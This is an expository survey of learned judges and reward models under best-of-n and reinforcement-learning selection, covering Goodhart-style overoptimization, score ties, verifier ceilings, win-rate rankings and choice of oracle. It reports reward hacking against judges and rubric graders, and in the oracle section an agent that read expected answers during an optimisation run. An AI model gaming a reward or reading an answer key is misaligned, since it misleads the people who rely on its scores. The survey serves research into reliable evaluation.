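# Learned judges under selection pressure, and whether win-rate rankings survive a change of judge

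## Learned judges, selection and win rates

A learned judge is a model that grades the outputs of other models. Developers use one when no answer key exists and paying people to read every output would cost too much, as with summaries, medical explanations or open-ended chat. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, and they work poorly when many different answers could be good. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models took over the grading, both for evaluation and as a source of training signal.

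A judge's scores can decide which of several answers a user sees, which answers a model in training learns to repeat, and which model stands at the top of a leaderboard. In each case the score stands in for real quality. To find out how well it does so, researchers compare it with an oracle, the source they treat as correct, such as an answer key or a set of careful human labels. (Many papers call it "gold".)

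### Kinds of judge

The reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a language model with a small extra output layer learns to give each answer a single number, higher for the answer people chose. Training minimises

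$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Only the difference between two answers to one prompt enters the loss. Nothing in it fixes how a score on one prompt should compare with a score on another, which matters when someone pools the scores from a thousand prompts and computes a single correlation.

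A verifier learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect and outputs the probability that an answer is right. Lambert calls this type an outcome reward model and traces it to the 2021 work that introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That verifier makes a prediction after every token, so the user has to combine the predictions into one score per answer by taking their average, minimum or product. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead. Running a program's unit tests also verifies an answer, but the check isn't learned, so it belongs with the oracles.

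A prompted language model needs only instructions to act as a judge, not additional training. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. It instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain itself briefly, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. Other prompts require a numeric score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a template that requires some reasoning and then an integer from 1 to 10, while *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one that allows only an integer from 0 to 9. Because both scales have only ten possible scores, a judge using either one to score sixteen answers to the same prompt must give some of them the same score.

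A rubric grader breaks quality into separate criteria and checks them one by one. The criteria usually belong to the prompt: in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted items for each question. The grader, itself a language model, then marks each item as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as

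$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Take three criteria with weights 5, 3 and −2. An answer that meets the one worth 5, misses the one worth 3 and avoids the fault earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that does everything asked earns 1, and so does a much better answer that does everything asked.

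### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Pointwise judging scores each answer alone, while pairwise judging compares two answers and picks the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics, most preference collection uses pairwise formats, but reward modelling, rubric grading and feedback to students need an absolute score.

A pointwise score does not depend on which other answers are in the set, or on their order. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) builds its grader around this property, and notes that a pairwise judge assigns no value to a single answer. Some pairwise judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first, and others whichever comes second. Li and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to ask twice with the answers swapped and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Such a tie means that the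 judge's verdicts were inconsistent, whereas a pointwise tie may mean only that the scale was too coarse to separate the answers.

Comparison costs more as well. Sixteen answers need 16 pointwise calls, but they form 120 pairs, and swapping the order doubles that to 240.

### Choosing, training and ranking

In best-of-n, a developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a model writes 16 answers to each prompt, each of 20 reward models scores all 16, and each reward model's top answer goes on to the final evaluation. Only the order of the scores matters, and ties for the top score are broken at random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with oracle quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.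 Perfect selection gets 0.90, while a judge that ties all four gets about 0.74 on average, the same as choosing at random.

Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. The model in training writes answers, the judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes for every answer an advantage

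$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

*COPO* (2025) explains that training makes answers that score above the group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Both *RePO* (2025) and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) try to fix this weakness.

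Dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 give advantages of about −0.58 for each of the three equal answers and 1.73 for the best. If the best reward is 0.71 instead of 0.90, the advantages hardly change. A difference of 0.01 caused by noise in the judge can therefore push the model as hard as a real difference in quality.

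Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both put selection pressure on outputs to score highly with the judge, and the pressure grows with n or with further training. However, a judge that works well for one may work less well for the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well but is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

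Ranking whole models is a different task because it combines verdicts over many prompts. In the best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 240,000 votes. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval replace the visitors' votes with a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts.

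The number of comparisons grows quickly when every model is compared with every other. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), comparing 22 models this way on 750 prompts took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Most benchmarks therefore compare all models with one fixed model, the anchor, which takes 16,500 comparisons in the same setting. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counted as half. A model with 400 wins, 50 ties and 300 losses against the anchor has a win rate of 425/750, or 56.7%. The choice of anchor also affects the ranking, by about as much as the choice of judge in these experiments.

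The alternative to a raw win rate is a Bradley-Terry fit, which gives each model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The fit finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. A gap of 0.2 in strength means the stronger model wins 55% of the time, and a gap of 1 means 73%. The reward model's loss, given earlier, uses the same formula with answers in place of models. If every model has been compared only with the anchor, the fit only reproduces the order of the win rates. It is useful when models have been compared with different opponents, because it gives more credit for a win over a strong model than for a win over a weak one. LMArena, the company that now runs the Arena, fits its leaderboards this way and publishes confidence intervals with them. An extension of the statistical model accounts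 for the style of the answers.

### Measuring agreement

Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge, scoring two answers to the same prompt, gives the higher score to the one the oracle rates higher. Some authors drop the pairs that the judge scores equally, and others count them as half right. This choice can change the accuracy a lot, so the figure means little without the tie rate, the share of pairs that the judge scores equally.

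When the oracle's labels are only right or wrong, researchers often use the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties again counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

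Correlation can refer to two quite different things. One can pool all answers to all prompts and correlate the judge's scores with the oracle's. Or one can first subtract from every score the average for its prompt, and correlate what remains. The pooled figure rewards a judge for knowing which prompts are hard. A constructed example shows how far the two can part:

| Answer | Prompt 1: judge | Prompt 1: oracle | Prompt 2: judge | Prompt 2: oracle |
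|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 90 | 3 | 40 |
| b | 8 | 80 | 4 | 30 |
| c | 9 | 70 | 2 | 20 |
| d | 7 | 60 | 3 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.91 over all eight answers but 0.32 within prompts. Best-of-4 with this judge picks answer c on the first prompt and answer b on the second, and neither is the best answer to its prompt. The two picks have an average oracle score of 50, the same as all eight answers, so random choice would have done just as well on average. Always picking the best answer would have averaged 65.

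Of the twelve pairs within prompts, the judge orders six correctly, orders four wrongly and ties two, a tie rate of 17%. Its pairwise accuracy is 60% if ties are excluded, or 58% if each tie counts as half correct. If the pass mark is 50 on the oracle's scale, every answer to the first prompt passes, every answer to the second fails, and the pooled AUC is a perfect 1, although the judge has been no help in choosing an answer. Real judges show a milder form of the same pattern. For one of them, Landesberg measured a correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts.

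For comparing two rankings of models, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and subtracts the share that the two rankings order oppositely from the share they order alike:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ordered alike} - \text{pairs ordered oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. Suppose that one judge ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The ten pairs are AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. The judges disagree about AB and DE and agree about the other eight, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. (A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.)

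A single swap between neighbours lowers tau by 0.2 among five models but by less than 0.01 among 22, which form 231 pairs, so the same tau can correspond to very different amounts of reshuffling. Tau also gives no special weight to the top of the list. If the second judge had ranked the models A, C, B, E, D, tau would again be 0.6, but the leader would have stayed first.

### Two questions about a judge

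One question about a learned judge is whether it still distinguishes between the answers left after selection has discarded the low-scoring ones. Another is whether the ranking of models depends on which judge gave the verdicts. Mostly separate groups of papers have studied these questions, but the underlying difficulty is much the same.

Judging is difficult here partly because the differences in quality are small. The answers left after selection are ones the judge already scores highly, and people mostly dispute the order of adjacent leaderboard entries, whose win rates differ by a few points. A judge can be right about every large difference and still get these small ones wrong.

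Adding prompts reduces the random error in a win rate, but not the error caused by a judge's systematic preferences, or judge bias. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several models as rubric graders against the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical prompts, the weakest grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria and wrongly refused only 1.0%. If this leniency affected all answers equally, the ranking would not change. But it helps some answers more than others, such as those that touch on a criterion's topic without making the required claim. Best-of-n selection and training with this grader will both favour such answers, and a model that tends to write them will rank higher under this grader than under a stricter one, however many prompts the benchmark has.

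## Why selection makes a judge less able to tell answers apart

A judge can agree well with the oracle on ordinary answers but much less well on the ones it has scored highest. Four mechanisms contribute to this. The answers that survive selection are closer in quality. The judge may give both good and excellent answers its top score. Selection favours answers that the judge overrates, because an inflated score helps an answer survive. Training also moves a model's answers away from those used to build the judge, and the judge may make larger errors on the new ones. All four make the judge less able to tell answers apart, but depending on the mechanism, further selection may still help, stop helping, or do harm.

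### Survivors that are closer together

Suppose that score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Rescale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call them $S$ and $Q$. Then

$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of quality that the judge misses, a standard normal variable independent of $S$. Selection by score narrows the spread of $S$ but leaves $E$ alone. If a fraction $k$ of the variance of $S$ remains, the covariance of score and quality among the survivors is $rk$, and the variance of quality is $r^2k + 1 - r^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation among the survivors:

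$$r_{\text{survivors}} = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{r^2k + 1 - r^2}}.$$

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A perfect judge escapes it, since $r = 1$ makes the formula equal to 1 for every $k$. For a good but imperfect judge with $r = 0.8$ the loss is large:

| Answers compared | Score variance left ($k$) | Standard deviation of quality | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
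| All | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Top 10% by score | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.48 | about 65% |
| Top 1% by score | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.38 | about 61% |

The judge is the same in every row, and its errors are as large for ordinary answers as for excellent ones. But the survivors' scores are closer together, so errors of the same size reverse more pairs. The survivors still differ considerably in quality. The standard deviation of quality never falls below 0.6, however tight the selection, and the judge never detected almost any of the variation that remains. A low correlation among top-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that the judge works worse on them.

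It also does not make selection harmful. Let $m_n$ be the expected largest value among $n$ standard normal draws. Best-of-n picks an answer with expected score $m_n$, and because $E$ averages zero at every score, that answer's expected quality is $r\,m_n$. An oracle that picked the best of the same $n$ answers would get $m_n$. With $r = 0.8$, the judge therefore achieves 80% of the oracle's gain at every $n$. Its choice is better than an average answer by 1.23 standard deviations of quality at $n = 10$, 2.01 at $n = 100$ and 2.59 at $n = 1{,}000$, compared with 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for the oracle. The judge orders the top answers poorly but still better than chance, so each extra sample raises expected quality a little.

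### Answers the judge overrates

The winner's score nevertheless becomes more and more misleading. Suppose now that the score equals quality plus independent normal noise with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an answer whose score is $u$ above the average has an expected quality only

$$u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

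above the average. The fraction equals $r^2$, or 0.64 for the judge in the table, so 36% of the winner's lead is overrating. At $n = 10$ this judge overstates the quality of its choice by 0.69 standard deviations, and at $n = 1{,}000$ by 1.46. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If it were the only effect, they point out, quality would always go on rising with the score.

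That conclusion depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and studies the average quality of answers that score above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back to the average for all answers, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit, as in the normal case above.

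Even very rare errors can make a judge bad at picking the best answer from a large sample, as a constructed example shows. Imagine a judge that orders answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge score it above every normal answer. These overrated answers are of average quality, and the judge's ranking among them is unrelated to quality. The judge still orders 99.9% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 includes an overrated answer 1% of the time and gains 1.52 standard deviations of quality over a random answer. Best-of-100 gains 2.27. But best-of-1,000 includes at least one overrated answer 63% of the time and gains only 1.19, and best-of-10,000 gains almost nothing.

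Kwa and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in a real judge, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, but the result for 30,000 strings of random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores, and the best ones scored only modestly above ordinary answers. These findings are mildly reassuring, but a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and 16,000 answers would probably not reveal a fault that occurs once in a million. Their results for selection also require the error to be independent of quality, which they say is probably not true in practice.

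### Scores that run out at the top

A judge limited to integer scores from 1 to 10 cannot give any answer an enormous score, which is why Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards. But such a scale also produces more ties at the maximum, which best-of-n can only break at random.

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when answers are either right or wrong, the success rate of best-of-n converges to the share of correct answers among those with the highest score the judge actually uses. Suppose a judge gives that score to 20% of all answers to a problem, and 60% of those are correct. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one gets the highest score is already 97%. More samples mostly add tied answers, so the success rate stays near 60%.

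In the normal model, where quality varies continuously, a coarse scale limits the quality that selection can reach. Suppose the judge with $r = 0.8$ gives its maximum score to the top 10% of answers and cannot separate them. The expected quality of its choice can never exceed 1.40 standard deviations above average, about what the same judge reaches with a fine scale at $n = 16$. With the fine scale, it would reach 2.59 at $n = 1{,}000$. A later section covers whether a real judge's top scores hide such differences or the answers are equally good.

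The coarsest scale has two values, accept and reject. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers to a problem, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). Of all answers, a share $pt$ are correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. A system that submits one accepted answer at random can therefore do no better than

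$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

With $n$ samples there is also a chance that the judge accepts none of them. Writing $s = pt + (1-p)f$ for the probability of accepting any one sample, Iyengar gives the exact success rate as

$$\frac{pt}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^n\big).$$

For $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69:

| Samples | Some sample is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
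|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 69% |

In small samples the judge's false positives do little harm, because most of the failures come from not having a correct answer at all. Later they account for nearly every failure. Raising $t$ to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 71%, while halving $f$ would lift it to 82%. (That $f$ may itself rise when a model trains against the judge is a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

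The ceiling also depends heavily on the problem. The same judge has a ceiling of 90% on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 16% on one that it solves 2% of the time. The ceiling for a benchmark can't be calculated from its average $p$, because problems vary so much in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The figure Iyengar reports is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

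Using more judges does not necessarily help either. If several judges vote on each answer, both $t$ and $f$ change, and the ceiling falls whenever voting multiplies $f$ by more than it multiplies $t$. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept a wrong answer that fools most judges, but it is also more likely to accept a correct answer that most of them recognise, so a rise in $f$ does not always lower the ceiling. If $t$ starts at 0.9, voting can multiply it by at most 1.11, so a rise in $f$ from 0.10 to 0.12 would lower the ceiling. Iyengar found that voting lowered the ceiling on a subset of MATH, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

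### Answers unlike those the judge learned from

Strong selection can also change the distribution of the judge's errors, which we have so far treated as fixed, because it favours answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a judge may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

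Most later work on the subject starts from their paper. Measuring overoptimisation requires far more labels than people can cheaply supply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer the oracle scored higher as better, and trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used best-of-n and reinforcement learning to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model by the judges' scores, and recorded how the oracle scored the results.

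To put the strength of selection on a scale, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible answers by the judge's score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in that ranking. Without selection $u$ is uniform. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, so, if there are no ties,

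$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.8 for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value in the experiments. (The logarithms are natural, and the unit is the nat.)

The judges' own scores kept climbing, while the oracle's score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two curves fitted the oracle's score well:

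$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and from judge to judge. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, a hypothetical judge with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-n formula would have its peak at $d = 2.5$, or $n$ of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the formula correctly predicted the results beyond 1,000.

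Under the normal model, the formula would have only its $\alpha$ term. For large $n$, $m_n$ is approximately $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the expected gain $r\,m_n$ is nearly proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. The $\beta$ term measures the departure from the normal model. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart causes most of this departure, though they did not test that explanation separately. The $\beta$ term shrank smoothly as the judges grew larger. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

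Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or harm, so KL is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. Penalising divergence during training had about the same effect on the oracle's score as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings. The study's main weakness is that its oracle is a reward model from the same family as the judges and may share some of their errors. If it does, overoptimisation against human opinion would set in sooner than these curves suggest.

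### How much data the judge learned from

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of training data. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons and selection may use a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

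where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $q$ is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. (They write $p$ for it.) The reasoning behind the second limit is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2qM$ bear on the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even someone who learned the exact quality of all the relevant ones could only pick the best of them, and the expected best of $m$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log m}$. It follows that $n$ should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons. Selecting harder than that adds risk without raising the attainable gain.

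A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the oracle, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and Aouad and colleagues recorded its gain at the best $n$. For the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so the data clearly rule out fast growth. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$, which explained 99.0% and did slightly better when the smallest judge learned from noisy labels. Tests on the two larger judges with noiseless labels favoured the square root. Under either formula, more data brings diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

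### The top scores of right and wrong answers

For problems with a definite answer, best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct samples exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, published in October 2026, build a theory on this observation. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Going from one sample to two helps if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. But the highest of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above its mean, so for large $n$ the group with the wider spread wins, whichever has the higher mean. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls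 to zero. The two maxima draw level at about

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The other combinations give steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a recovery.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score and wrong answers had a larger variance in score, which is the condition for eventual decline. With the published figures, the formula gives a turning point $n^*$ of roughly 20 for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, and one beyond the 10,000 available answers for Skywork's Llama-based model on MATH. These figures describe whole datasets, but each problem has its own turning point.

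Variance is also an imperfect guide to the top scores. In the RAMO figures, the scores of wrong answers have a longer tail below the mean than above it, and unusually low scores do not help a wrong answer win. This may partly explain why the predicted decline is hard to see in the averages. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at $n = 32$ to 39.5% at $n = 8{,}192$. Among the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. They propose estimating $n^*$ for each problem from the scores alone and stopping sampling there. This raised the final accuracy on the reward-hacking cases to 8.6%, and over all problems it saved 28% of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

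### A judge with the wrong target

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a model simple enough to solve by hand. The correct answer to a question is a number. A trained model draws $k$ numbers from a normal distribution, and the judge gives each a score that falls with the square of its distance from the judge's target, which may differ from the correct answer. The system then picks one of the $k$ numbers at random, favoring high scores more strongly at lower temperatures. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring number, which is best-of-n.

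More samples always help if the judge's target is close enough to the truth. If the target is far off, the error can fall and then rise as samples are added, so there is an optimal number of samples. Suppose the truth is 1, the proposals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's target is 2. A single proposal has an expected squared error of 2. With four samples, the one nearest the judge's target is around 1 on average, and the error drops to about 0.5. With very many samples, the chosen proposal is almost exactly 2, and the error rises to 1. A higher temperature limits this rise by making the selection less strict, and Halder and Pehlevan show that there is also an optimal temperature.

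Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same pattern in answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, with Mistral-7B as the judge, and found an optimal number of samples and an optimal temperature. They call the agreement with the theory qualitative. In theory, the error shrinks as $1/k^2$ when the judge's target is exactly right, but in their conference slides (2026) they report that with a nearly ideal judge the error of Llama-3-8B shrank only as $1/k^{0.19}$. They can fit this slower rate by assuming that the model rarely proposes answers near the truth, but the assumption adds a free parameter.

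### Why the predictions differ

The theories disagree partly because they measure different things. Accuracy cannot exceed 100% and squared error cannot fall below zero, but normally distributed quality has no upper limit. So a gain that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$ and an error that shrinks like $1/k^2$ may both describe a judge that works.

The real conflict is over very strong selection. In the joint normal model, quality keeps rising indefinitely, while in the theory of Aouad and colleagues it rises until the data run out and then stays level. Quality never declines in either, because a higher-scoring answer is always better on average. Aouad and colleagues ensure this by setting the judge's score equal to an answer's expected quality given the comparisons. A trained network only approximates that expectation, and may do so poorly for unusual answers, which is where Gao and colleagues locate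 the decline. The experiments behind the square-root-logarithmic law do not contradict Gao and colleagues, because each point on its curve is a judge's gain at its best $n$, before any decline.

Yano and colleagues get a decline with normal scores, without heavy tails, because they let the spread of the scores depend on whether the answer is right. The joint normal model rules this out by assuming that the judge's errors have the same spread at every level of quality. Halder and Pehlevan take a different approach and reach nearly the same condition. According to their slides, choosing by score helps if higher scores go with smaller losses, but too much selection can hurt if scores vary most for the answers with large losses. In their regression model the harm is limited, because the error can only approach that of the judge's own target. The best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues has no such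 limit, but it is a formula fitted up to 10 nats, and there is little reason to trust it far beyond that.

Which of these cases applies depends on the judge's errors among its highest-scoring answers, and accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to those errors. At $n = 10{,}000$, the judge with $r = 0.8$, which orders 80% of random pairs correctly, chooses a much better answer than the judge that orders 99.9% correctly. To find out which case applies, a developer has to compare the judge with an oracle on the answers the judge selects, at the $n$ or the stage of training that matters.

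## Choosing what to check the judge against

Of the possible oracles, answer keys and executable tests are the most trustworthy, followed by expert labels, crowd votes and panels of stronger judges. A large reward model that researchers declare to be the truth gives the weakest evidence about real quality. The order by cost is different, because an answer key is nearly free to apply once someone has written it, while expert labels cost money for every answer.

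### The available oracles

Grading against an answer key gives the same result however persuasive a model's wrong answer is. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, hard to game and need few resources to run exist today only in formal domains, such as proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Even in these domains, the model must not be able to read the key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that read the expected answers during an optimisation run.

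An answer key can also reject a right answer worded differently from the reference. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models on factual questions and counted an answer as right if either the key or an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of items.

Most answer keys cover only the final answer. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), all 256 audited runs of a working search service passed the answer check, but only a third passed every check on the evidence behind the answer. Another third cited sources that were not independent of one another. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid this limit by using access-control rules that a computer can execute. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so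 a program can list every minimal set of facts that justifies each decision. This makes a model's reasons as checkable as its answers. Few real tasks are small and formal enough for this method.

Experts can judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether medical advice is sound, but their labels can't settle cases on which competent experts disagree. For subjective tasks, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) suggests treating the true label as unobserved and human labels as estimates of it. Crowd votes are cheaper and show what readers prefer, which is the right target for some products. But readers who can't check a medical claim may well prefer an incorrect answer.

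A panel of stronger judges can grade thousands of open-ended answers, but its votes carry less information than their number suggests. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average error varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

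More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The panel's majority was right on 93% of those pairs, but on only 68% of 300 safety comparisons, where its average member was right 71% of the time. A panel can reveal errors that stronger models recognise, but its agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

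In a synthetic experiment, researchers treat a large reward model as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did, and can vary the judge's size, training data or faults. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, takes a reward model's scores for 60,000 summaries as their true quality. The judge under test gives the same scores except at the top of the range, where errors were added deliberately. Such an experiment shows how a selection method performs when the judge has a known fault, but not whether real judges have that fault or whether people would agree with the large reward model.

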